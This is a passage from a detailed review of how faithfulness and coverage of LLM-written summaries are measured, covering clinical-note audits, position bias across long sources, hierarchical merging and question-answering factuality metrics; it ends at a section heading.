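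Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues reported much lower figures in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). They all worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software for clinicians, and their first prompts came from its product. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, most from mock consultations recorded for research. GPT-4 wrote the notes in nearly all the experiments, under varying instructions, and clinicians wrote them in one. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and every sentence of the transcript with the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

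In a study by Asgari and colleagues, human checkers found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences and judged that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations were major more often than omissions were (44% against 17%), and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84) because omissions were much more common overall.

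The averages also combine results from good and bad procedures. One set of instructions produced 4 major hallucinations in 25 notes. When the model first had to extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, the number of major hallucinations rose to 25. The best instructions eliminated major omissions from a set of 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues argue that their best results had lower error rates than earlier research had found in clinicians' notes. In their direct comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

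### Converting between units

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the one from Asgari and colleagues. Much of this variation may be because the teams counted different things. The next table converts several results to the average number of errors per summary.

| Audit | Published rate | Average per summary |
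|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, books | 9% to 31% of claims not rated faithful | 2 to 9 claims |
| Adams and colleagues, hospital stays | 18% of clinical elements wrong | 5 elements |
| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits (GPT-4) | 42% of summaries with a hallucination | 0.5 hallucinations |
| Asgari and colleagues, consultations | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated | 0.4 sentences |
| Asgari and colleagues, consultations | 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 3.8 sentences |

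The two GPT-4 audits look similar when errors are counted per document. In the Tortus study, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. If the hallucinated sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one, which is close to the 42% of emergency summaries that contained a hallucination.

The omission rate is also low because the 49,590 transcript sentences include greetings, repetitions and small talk that no note should include. The omissions would be a larger percentage of the clinically relevant sentences. Measuring coverage requires the number of those sentences, which is not in the published figures.

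None of these conversions accounts for the severity of errors, and few medical studies do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Frontier models of 2026 and the claim that summarisation is solved

The models in these audits are old, and some researchers had already declared the problem nearly solved when GPT-4 was new. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) compared summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human-written ones, using texts the models had not been trained on. It concluded that the machine summaries were more fluent and more factual, and that much of the earlier research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

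Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite verdict after testing five leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models summarised Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, human raters saw the original and six summaries, five by the models and one by a person. The summaries were in random order, and the raters did not know who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (a quality close to coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

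Three people rated each set. They came from a pool of 167 who had passed a test comparing their ratings with experts', out of 787 who took it. Agreement was between 0.70 and 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. It was high partly because the researchers retrained raters when agreement dropped below 0.70 and excluded those who differed too much from the others. Nobody can check a summary of a long novel quickly, a harder problem that Kim and colleagues had avoided by hiring people who already knew the books.

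The human summaries scored higher than those of every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers, and differences in conciseness were mostly not statistically significant. In a follow-up test on 120 sources, the human summary won 71% of comparisons on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness, but 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence. Asking the models to list the main claims first, or to check and revise a draft, lowered the human win rate on faithfulness only to 65% and 64%, respectively.

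The human summaries in the main test were already public, so the models might have been trained on them. Liu and colleagues therefore paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI. With these new summaries, the human lead over the models in informativeness and faithfulness grew for all five kinds of source. The team also had the models summarise the team's own unpublished paper. GPT-5.4's abstract named Claude as the model closest to human quality, though the paper named GPT, and Claude Opus 4.6's abstract gave the wrong measure of agreement. Someone who read only these abstracts would have no reason to doubt either statement.

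Liu and colleagues attribute the more favourable verdicts of earlier studies partly to the question raters were asked. When people choose the summary they prefer overall, they can pick a fluent one even though it leaves out more. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because nothing in a summary shows what is missing. In one comparison, averaged over the five kinds of source, human summaries led by 0.38 points for informativeness and 0.34 for faithfulness, while machine summaries led by 0.09 for coherence and 0.05 for conciseness. A rater would have to give style more than five times as much weight as content to prefer the machine summary, which is possible for someone who has not read the source and can judge little besides style.

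This explanation is incomplete, however, because people asked for an overall preference do not always choose the machine. Raters in the 2026 study also ranked the human writers higher overall, in 66% to 90% of comparisons with each model. They had the source in front of them and had to score informativeness and faithfulness, so they may have paid more attention to content when ranking. The two studies also used different sources and different human summaries.

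The disagreement may also come from the evidence that checkers use. A checker who uses only the source counts a true statement as an error if the source doesn't contain it, while a checker who can consult other evidence might accept it.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split summaries into claims, with GPT-5.4 as the checker. When GPT-5.4 had only the source, it found support for a larger share of the human writers' claims than of the models' claims in four of the five collections. In the Chinese novels, for instance, the human summaries scored 0.84 and the models' scored 0.77 to 0.79. The exception was science news, where the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models' averaged 0.74. The human texts in that collection are news articles about research papers, and their writers often add background for general readers. When GPT-5.4 could also use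 web pages, the human texts scored higher there too.

Both kinds of checking are valid, but they suit different readers. Accurate background helps someone learning about a scientific topic, but someone who needs to know what a particular paper reported could mistake it for one of the paper's findings, so source-only checking is the better test for that reader. Source-only checking also favoured the human writers in most of the collections, so it cannot explain much of the disagreement with the 2023 study. The scores need some caution because GPT-5.4 was both the checker and one of the systems being compared, and automatic checkers had performed poorly on the novels in *FABLES*. The human ratings of faithfulness, which do not have this weakness, agree with the scores.

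The researchers tested the models between March and May 2026. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer. The lead of human summaries over AI summaries may also depend on the length of the source. When AI judges scored summaries of scientific papers, the human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third.

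## Controlled experiments on document length and position

Readers in *FABLES* noticed that some book summaries dwelt on the ending, which may be because of its position in the text or its importance to the plot. Experimenters try to separate such causes by changing one thing at a time. They can reorder the same documents, add documents one by one, or ask for a longer summary of the same source.

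Each of these changes can affect more than length or position. News articles about one event can go in any order, but a scientific paper is harder to follow when its results come before its methods, so moving a section may make the summary worse for reasons unrelated to the section's new position. Adding a document adds content as well as length. A longer summary has room for more facts, and the extra ones may be harder to get right.

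### Lost in the middle

Much of this research tests whether summarisers share a weakness first found in question answering. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an influential test in which Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the position of the relevant information in a long input. The models answered best when it was at the beginning or end, and did worse when it was in the middle. Accuracy plotted against position therefore forms a U, and researchers call the weakness "lost in the middle".

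The transformer architecture may be partly responsible. In the models behind chatbots, each token can use information only from the tokens before it (causal masking), and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it (a residual connection). *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that these two features can give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle in a model with a finite number of layers. Training may strengthen or weaken the effect, so its size in a given model has to be measured experimentally.

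In 2024, Mathieu Ravaut and colleagues found that summaries drew mostly on the beginning and end of the source, across several models and collections of documents. This result concerns which parts of the source the summaries covered, not whether they reported those parts accurately.

### Faithfulness to each document

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) asked whether summaries are also less accurate about the middle of the source. They expected so because earlier studies had found that models hallucinate more when they are uncertain, and a model may be uncertain about a passage to which it gives little attention.

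The experiments used six collections. In four, each source had five documents, with each section of a scientific paper counted as a document. DiverseSumm, a news collection, had ten documents per source. Average source length in these five collections ranged from about 800 to 7,600 words. The sixth, SummHay, had 100 documents and about 88,000 words per source. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral wrote the summaries. For SummHay, the team reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to save computing costs.

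An automatic checker, MiniCheck, scored how well each document supported each sentence of a summary. Averaging those scores for each document would have mixed faithfulness with coverage. Suppose a summary of five documents has five sentences, each accurately stating something from a different document. Each document would support only one of the five sentences and score 20%, even though the summary contains no errors.

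Wan and colleagues therefore counted each sentence only towards the document that supported it best. If M(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the checker's score for sentence sⱼ against document dᵢ, the sentence's score is the largest M(dᵢ, sⱼ) over all the documents. In the example, all five documents now score 100%. A sentence that no document supports still counts against whichever document scores highest, which adds some noise. A separate method of matching sentences to documents produced the same trend.

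The U shape appeared in four of the six collections, where the summaries were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last. The Mixtral models' summaries were skewed more towards the opening documents, especially for scientific papers. Faithfulness for DiverseSumm was closer to a straight line, perhaps partly because the models were instructed to combine information from all the documents in that collection. For SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle. Gemini was more faithful to the middle than to the ends, but less faithful on average than the other two models.

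MiniCheck's judgements were often wrong. Its balanced accuracy averaged 63.3% across eight collections of summaries that people had already checked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck reached 84.8% on the medical papers in PubMed but 49.3% on DiverseSumm, so the straight line for DiverseSumm is weak evidence.

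Even so, the checker's mistakes are unlikely to have created the U shape, because MiniCheck compared the summary with one document at a time, without information about the order. The middle sections of scientific papers may be harder to summarise or check. But MultiNews and MultiXScience also show a U shape, and their documents are in random order, so the middle ones should be no harder than the others.

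GPT-4o was a slightly better checker when it could read the whole source, with an average accuracy of 64.1%, but it was also sensitive to document order. Reordering the documents changed its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the collection, even though the summaries were the same. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a summary against each document separately.

### Moving the key documents

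In the reordering test, the team ranked the documents in each source by their similarity to a human-written reference summary. GPT-4o then summarised the source with the highest-ranked documents first, in the middle or last. With five documents, a middle arrangement might run 4-2-1-3-5, where 1 is the highest-ranked. The team left DiverseSumm out of this test because it has no reference summaries.

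| Collection | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first, but the scores don't support the second part of that conclusion. Putting the important documents first never gave the best result, and it did worse than putting them last in every collection except PubMed. Putting them in the middle gave the worst result in MultiNews and MultiXScience but the best in ArXiv and PubMed, where the differences were small.

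The team also reports that scores differed most from the original, by 4.3 points on average, when the key documents were in the middle. That average ignores direction, and in the two collections of papers the scores rose. In MultiNews and MultiXScience, all three arrangements scored below the original order, which was itself random. Position alone doesn't explain why sorting by importance would lower the score in every arrangement.

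The largest effect was in SummHay, by far the longest collection. The score was 84.6 with the key documents last, 21.9 points higher than with them first and 18.1 points higher than with them in the middle. For a source that long, document order could affect the summary's accuracy more than any difference between models in the human audits. However, the result comes from one model and an automatic checker.

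The effect of position can reverse on other tasks. In a test of open-ended question answering in English, Spanish and Danish, *Lost-in-the-Later* reports that models tended to overlook information that came later in the text, and that only about 50% to 76% of their output came from the text. Models that reason step by step before answering used the text even less. Moving the key documents to the end, which helped GPT-4o with SummHay, may therefore make another system worse.

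### Adding documents one at a time

To study length, Wan and colleagues had the models summarise one document, then the same document plus a second, and so on, and checked each summary against its source documents. They left out SummHay because repeating this for 100 documents would have cost too much.

On ArXiv and PubMed, faithfulness fell at first as documents were added, then rose again beyond a certain length. On MultiNews, it rose for most models as the source grew. On MultiXScience, which has the shortest sources, models strongly favored the opening documents. Wan and colleagues suggest that models "switch modes" at some length and start to focus on the documents near the end, which would also explain the result on SummHay.

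The scoring method may explain part of the recovery. Each sentence receives its best score against any document, so adding documents can raise the score of an unchanged sentence but never lower it. The initial fall is more convincing than the recovery because it happened despite this effect.

This test also covers a narrow range of lengths. Its longest sources had ten documents and about 7,600 words on average, which is under 13,000 tokens by Google's estimate. Windows of a million tokens are about 80 times as large. The test's curve changes direction within the first few thousand words, so it is a poor basis for predicting what happens at that scale.

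### Which parts of the source reach the summary

*Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) defines position bias by comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. For example, a model is biased if it draws mainly on the opening of an article when the human writer draws mainly on the end, but not if both draw on the opening. The comparison is needed because journalists put the main facts first, so an unbiased summary of a news article may take most of its content from the opening.

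The comparison requires tracing each summary sentence back to the source. Ravaut and colleagues, like many others, did this by counting word sequences that the two texts share. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method fails for abstractive summaries and creates some of the patterns that researchers have attributed to the models.

For example, suppose a summary of the notice about the Mill Lane footbridge contains the sentence "Corrosion has shut the bridge." The information comes from the first sentence of the notice, which shares no bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) with the summary sentence. The last sentence of the notice, about the detour, contains "the bridge", so a program that matches bigrams would trace the statement to the end of the notice.

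Rahimi and colleagues instead used a cross-encoder, a transformer that processes two sentences together and scores how close they are in meaning. For each summary sentence, they ranked every source sentence by its score. They kept the source sentences that ranked above the sharpest drop in scores and scored at least half a standard deviation above the average.

The team compared the cross-encoder and bigram matching with the choices of professional annotators, who had traced 2,000 summaries of news articles to their sources. On XSum, a collection whose summaries reword the articles heavily, 78% of the sentences that the cross-encoder picked were right, compared with 50% for bigram matching. Bigram matching also picked too few sentences from the beginnings of articles and too many from the endings.

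With the new method, the U shape disappeared for short texts. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. When summarizing articles in the CNN/DailyMail collection, they took less from the opening than human writers did and more from the middle and later parts. On a scale from 0 (the start of the text) to 1 (the end), the human summaries drew on an average position of 0.32 and the models' summaries on 0.36 to 0.42, which is one to three sentences later in a 30-sentence article.

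Rahimi and colleagues also joined 500 pairs of texts from each of three collections and swapped the order within each pair. In 27 of 30 comparisons, the order made no significant difference to which parts of a text the models drew on. They take this as evidence that models respond more to content than to position.

However, order did affect how much the models took from each text. The difference was statistically significant in 13 of 15 comparisons, and in 11 of these the models took more from the text when it came second. Both exceptions were from Llama, which drew on 3.41 sentences of a dialogue when it came first and 2.58 when it came second. The content was the same in both orders, so a preference for important content can't explain the difference.

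For longer sources, the result depended on the type of document. The models' summaries of US government reports drew on much the same parts of the source as human summaries did. Their summaries of scientific papers took too much from the beginning and end, even by the more accurate method, which partly supports the earlier finding. Mistral took 38% of its content from the first part of a paper, while human writers took 27%.

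Rahimi and colleagues claim to refute "lost in the middle" for groups of news articles. One of their arguments is that the median position from which the models drew content was near the midpoint of the source. This is weak evidence, because a summary drawn half from the first tenth of the source and half from the last tenth could have the same median. Their comparison of the full distributions of positions is stronger evidence. For four of the five models, the cumulative distribution never differed from that of the human writers by more than three percentage points, but for Mistral the gap reached 22 points.

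There is also evidence that models can neglect the middle of a document when human writers do not. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models wrote question-focused summaries and extracted passages from the source as evidence. Every model without additional training took a disproportionate share of its evidence from the beginning or end of the source. The human summaries drew evenly on the whole source in all but one collection, where they favoured the end. The way the documents are organised therefore doesn't account for the models' choices. Rewording is also less of a problem in this test, because extracted passages stay close to the wording of the source.

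These results do not directly contradict the U shape that Wan and colleagues found, because a model can draw on the middle of a source as often as a person does and still misreport it. The studies also used different models. The most capable one Rahimi and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Wan and colleagues included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither group tested the million-token models of late 2026.

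Conversations need a separate test because they aren't structured like news articles or scientific papers. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) built one, *PoSum-Bench*, from formal meetings, casual conversations and customer service exchanges in English and French. They say that language models often overemphasise the beginning or end of a conversation and neglect the middle.

Their measure compares the meaning of sentences in the summary with that of sentences in the conversation, and gives the direction and size of the bias. It needs no human-written summary, so it is practical for call centres and other places that don't have one. But without one, the measure can't separate a model's preference from the structure of the conversation. In many customer service calls, the customer explains the problem near the start and the agent settles it near the end, so a good summary would draw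 heavily on both parts.

### Errors near the end of the summary

A statement's accuracy can also depend on its position in the summary. Adams and colleagues found that hospital summaries became less accurate from beginning to end, and a later experiment found the same tendency in newer models. In that experiment, models summarised long documents from four domains, and the researchers divided each summary into five parts and scored the faithfulness of each part automatically. The last part was usually the least faithful. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia texts of about 7,000 tokens, the five parts scored 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64, in order.

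The drop was greater in longer summaries, and here the length of the summary mattered more than the length of the source. Summary length may explain why the result seems to conflict with the U shape, which implies that models are fairly accurate about the end of a source. Summaries often follow the order of their source, so their last sentences should benefit from that accuracy. But the summaries Wan and colleagues studied averaged 7 to 16 sentences, while some in this experiment ran past 30.

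Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. The researchers tested it on Wikipedia sources of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and asked for both a standard and a long summary of each. The last part of the summary was clearly the least faithful in only two of these 16 combinations, and the gap did not grow steadily with the length of the source.

The researchers suspected that attention was the reason, because Qwen2.5 can use a sliding window like Longformer's, which compares each token only with nearby text. When they turned the window off, the last part of the summary became less faithful relative to the others in 12 of the 16 combinations and stayed the same in four. On average, it went from 0.6 points better than the rest of the summary to 2.5 points worse. This change is small compared with the drop of about 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B, so the window is probably only part of the explanation.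 Turning off a feature can also affect a model in other ways.

### Instructions and training that target position

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which part of the input to focus on. Wan and colleagues tried this with the first, middle and last documents, and found that it partly worked for GPT-4o. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or end tended to improve faithfulness to that part. Telling it to focus on the middle improved faithfulness to the middle document for ArXiv and DiverseSumm. But faithfulness to the middle document was highest when the model was told to focus on the beginning for PubMed, and on the end for DiverseSumm. Such instructions are also of limited use to someone who has not read the source and does not know where the important content is.

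*Unstructured Evidence Attribution* tested whether training could reduce the bias, using a training set called SUnsET. Models trained on documents in their normal order extracted more evidence but remained about as biased towards the ends of the source. Training on shuffled documents could also reduce the bias, but the citations and evidence were of lower quality than after normal-order training.

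### Whether to summarise in pieces

Wan and colleagues tested four alternatives to a single ordinary request with GPT-4o, and all of them produced less faithful summaries in every collection. Two were versions of hierarchical merging, which might be expected to help because the model first summarizes each document separately. One version merged two summaries at a time, and the other merged them all at once. The third method was incremental updating. In the fourth, the model wrote summaries from different orderings of the source and then combined them.

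With incremental updating, the position effect remained and coverage of the middle documents got worse. For three of the collections, some middle documents had no sentences in the final summary. At each step, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, which preserved the first document, or to rewrite it around the newest one.

The sources in this test were short enough for GPT-4o to read at once, so splitting them did not let the model handle more text, and each round of merging could add more errors. The team notes that it did not tune its instructions thoroughly, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

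In the experiment on the five parts of a summary, by contrast, hierarchical merging improved faithfulness. When Llama 3.1 8B used Chang and colleagues' implementation, the faithfulness of the last part rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the average over all five parts rose from 0.72 to 0.77. Merging left a gap of 2 points between the last part and the rest, compared with 10.3 for a single request. The next smallest gap, 6.5 points, came from a version of the model with extra training on long outputs. The sources were about as long as some that GPT-4o had summarised better with a single request, but the model was much smaller and the summaries were longer. Either difference could explain why merging helped. The researchers regard merging as a workaround, because the model still can't write a long, faithful summary directly.

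Ou and Lapata tested merging on sources that were too long for one request, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They compared it with a single request that used a truncated source. In the table below, the first number in each cell measures how well the facts agree with a human-written summary, and the second measures how well the source supports them, according to an automatic checker called AlignScore. The last column shows the results of merging the intermediate summaries together with key sentences from the source.

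| Model and sources | Single request, truncated | Plain merging | Merging with key sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, court cases | 42.7 / 79.3 | 45.5 / 72.9 | 47.5 / 79.4 |
| 8B, books | 33.2 / 60.7 | 37.8 / 55.8 | 39.2 / 57.2 |
| 70B, court cases | 41.5 / 77.6 | 48.2 / 76.3 | 49.7 / 79.0 |
| 70B, books | 35.2 / 57.9 | 42.2 / 57.8 | 45.6 / 58.5 |

Plain merging matched the human summaries more closely in all four rows, presumably because it used the whole source. Its statements were less well supported by the source in all four rows, though by only 0.1 points in the last. This would reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since merging can improve coverage of a very long source while making individual statements less reliable. Adding key sentences from the source recovered all of the lost support in three of the four rows, but less than a third of it in the 8B model's book summaries. A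 second checker found almost no difference between the three methods, so the loss of support is less certain than the gain in coverage.

Ou and Lapata also tried replacing the intermediate summaries with source passages. Automatic checkers mostly scored the results higher, but the summaries dwelt on minor details such as casual dialogue and matched the human summaries much less closely. The researchers then checked the 70B model's summaries of one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*, claim by claim. The share of correct claims was 72.7% when key sentences supported the intermediate summaries, 60% with a single request, 59.1% with plain merging and 48.8% when key sentences replaced the intermediate summaries. The 72.7% and 59.1% figures would fit summaries of 22 claims each, a difference of only three correct claims.

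Some advice to practitioners is firmer than this evidence supports. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a guide by two employees of the Canadian bank CIBC, recommends hierarchical merging as a powerful way to reduce hallucinations from long documents. Its reasons are that long inputs spread a model's attention thinly and may not fit in its context window. The guide advises splitting the text where the topic changes, with an overlap of 10% to 20% between neighbouring chunks so that no discussion is cut in two.

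In the guide's example of the method, a model condenses a 150-page annual report into two pages, then uses those pages to find figures such as the ratio of debt to equity. This is a harder use than any in the experiments because the summary has to preserve exact numbers for a later question. If the two pages omit the debt figure, the model can only guess or report that it has no answer. Anthropic estimates that 150 pages is about 60,000 tokens, which current models can read in full. Pesaranghader and Li themselves consider the method less necessary for models with very large context windows, where they see it mainly as a way to save money and remove irrelevant text.

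## Using questions to test a summary automatically

Checking long summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. In one approach, software writes questions, a model answers them once from the summary and once from the original document, and a program compares the answers. As in the example with 200 facts, the result depends on whether the questions come from the summary or the document.

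### How the test works

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, divide the usual test of faithfulness into five steps:

1. Software picks out phrases from the summary, usually names and other noun phrases, to serve as expected answers.
2. A model writes a question for each phrase, using the summary as context.
3. A model tries to answer each question from the summary, and the software discards the question if the answer differs from the expected phrase.
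4. A model answers the remaining questions from the source.
5. A program scores the similarity of each answer to the expected phrase and averages the scores.

A test of coverage runs the other way. A model writes questions from the source, then tries to answer them from the summary. If there are m questions from the summary, with aᵢ as the summary's answer to question i and bᵢ as the source's answer, and n questions from the source, of which the summary answers k, then:

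- faithfulness score = [sim(a₁, b₁) + … + sim(aₘ, bₘ)] / m
- coverage score = k / n

Here sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. A common choice is word-level F1, which can fall well below 1 even when the answers agree. For example, "Mill Lane footbridge" and "footbridge" share one word, which is a third of the first answer and all of the second, so F1 is 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.

The notice about the Mill Lane footbridge shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a short summary reads, "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an engineer found rust in its supports." A longer one reads, "The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge after an engineer found rust in all eight supports. Repairs will cost £60,000 and should finish in August. Pupils must cross at the main road, where a crossing guard will be on duty all day."

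| Question | Notice | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the council close? | the footbridge | the footbridge | the footbridge |
| How many supports have rust? | two | no answer | eight |
| How much will repairs cost? | £40,000 | no answer | £60,000 |
| When should repairs finish? | June | no answer | August |
| Where must pupils cross? | the main road | no answer | the main road |
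| When will the guard be on duty? | mornings | no answer | all day |

The short summary answers one of the six questions, so its coverage is 17%. Questions written from it, such as "Who found the rust?", have the same answers in the notice, so its faithfulness is 100%. The long summary answers all six questions, so its coverage is 100%. Only two of those answers match the notice, so its faithfulness is 33%.

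A coverage test could count only correct answers, which would also cut the long summary's coverage to 33%. Some tests accept any answer because word matching is a crude way to check whether an answer is correct. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" mean the same thing but have an F1 of 0. They acknowledge that because their coverage score accepts any answer, it can reward a summary that answers a question wrongly.

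### Early versions

Two teams published tests of faithfulness along these lines in 2020. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes one of them, QAGS. In one of the paper's examples, a summary of a rugby report credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the report. QAGS normally used 20 questions per summary.

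On news summaries that stayed close to the wording of the articles, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best score based on shared words had a correlation of 0.30. On the heavily reworded summaries in XSum, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17. The human judges agreed less with one another on XSum, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve.

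Durmus, He and Diab (2020) built a similar test, *FEQA*, after finding that summarisers made more errors when they copied less from the source. One summary gave the date of birth of the world's oldest person as the date of death. A score based on shared words can miss this error because the date appears in the source, but asking "When did the world's oldest person die?" exposes it.

QuestEval added questions written from the source to those written from the summary. On expert-rated news summaries, scores from the summary-based questions alone had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings of factual consistency and 0.22 with ratings of relevance, which reward important content. Scores from the source-based questions alone had correlations of 0.31 and 0.38, respectively. This fits the idea that summary-based questions test faithfulness and source-based questions test coverage, though the two overlap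 considerably.

QuestEval also gives more weight to source questions that a human-written summary would probably answer. Its developers trained the weights on news summaries, and they note that a contract's buyer and seller might care about different questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and coverage, 2FC / (F + C). With equal weights and the simple marks in the table, the short footbridge summary would score 0.29, while the long one would score 0.50 despite its four false statements. It is therefore better to look at faithfulness and coverage separately.

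Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested which parts of the procedure matter most by replacing one at a time. Their best combination had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% at separating faithful from unfaithful news summaries. Replacing the question-writing model lowered this to between 67.0% and 75.1%, while replacing the answering model lowered it only to between 75.7% and 77.4%. All versions used the same model to decide whether a question had an answer. The best question-writing model produced long, clumsy questions of about 17 tokens that copied much of the summary's wording. The others produced questions of about 10 tokens, which were often more fluent but harder to answer.

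### Questions that inherit an error

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett found that QuestEval and QAFactEval were often good at judging whole summaries but poor at locating the errors in them. Researchers had assumed that low-scoring phrases would show where a summary was wrong, because these tests score each phrase separately. The study used news summaries in which people had marked the words that were wrong. A much simpler program, which flagged content words that did not appear in the source, located errors better than either test in every collection.

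Question-based tests can mark correct statements as errors, mainly because a question written from a faulty summary can contain the fault. One summary described someone who had been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The source mentioned the labels but not the 15 years. To test the phrase "matchbox labels", the software generated a question about what the person had been collecting for 15 years. Strictly, the source doesn't answer that question, so the test marks "matchbox labels" as an error although it is correct. People also ask false-premise questions like this one after reading a bad summary.

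Questions generated from a faulty summary often repeat its errors. In one collection of very short summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about faulty summaries repeated at least one word of unsupported content, compared with 45% for QuestEval, which writes shorter questions. On the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 93% of true phrases when the question contained no unsupported content, but 65% when it did. On the very short summaries, the difference was less than two percentage points, because QAFactEval rejected about a third of true phrases in either case.

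A shorter question leaves out the faulty detail, but it may also be too vague to have a single answer in the source. For example, one summary correctly placed heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only that answer in the summary, but the source also reported heavy rain elsewhere. A model using the source could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the test would then mark "Cambridgeshire" as wrong. Adding details from the summary would make the question more specific, but any of those details might be false.

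Kamoi and colleagues tested whether people could write better questions than QAFactEval generates automatically. Annotators wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, at three lengths. The shortest questions contained just enough to identify the phrase in the summary, the longest included as much of the summary as was reasonable, and the rest fell in between. When the researchers substituted the human questions for QAFactEval's own, the metric did not locate errors better at any of the three lengths.

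Results improved significantly when the researchers chose the best question for each phrase after the fact. Many phrases therefore had a suitable question, but choosing it required already knowing which phrases were wrong, and those are the errors the test is supposed to detect.

A better answering model would not solve the problem either. The ideal response to the question about 15 years of collecting is that the source has no answer, and that response makes the test reject a true phrase. "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" is also a correct answer to the question about rain. In the earlier experiments, too, stronger answering models barely helped QAFactEval, and the strongest of three in QAGS had the lowest correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail.

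Inherited errors do much less harm to a verdict on the whole summary. They occur only in summaries that already contain an error, so they lower scores that should be low anyway. This may explain why long questions worked best for Fabbri and colleagues but badly for Kamoi and colleagues. The findings come from short news summaries, but the reasoning doesn't depend on length. Users also most need to know which statement to check when a long summary contains one or two mistakes.

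One remedy is to ask smaller questions. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) split each summary into minimal question-and-answer pairs, with "someone" and "something" in place of details, and check whether the source supports each pair as a whole. If the source reports that a man with measles died of an unknown cause, but the summary gives measles as the cause, "Who died? A man" passes and "How did someone die? From measles" fails. Checking the pair also avoids the Cambridgeshire problem, because nobody has to guess which of several correct answers the question writer had in mind.

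But the choice of unit changes the score, as it did in the human audits. In the full version of the measles example, the summary scores 7 out of 12 with minimal pairs and 1 out of 5 with either older-style questions or atomic claims.

### LongSumEval and repairing a summary

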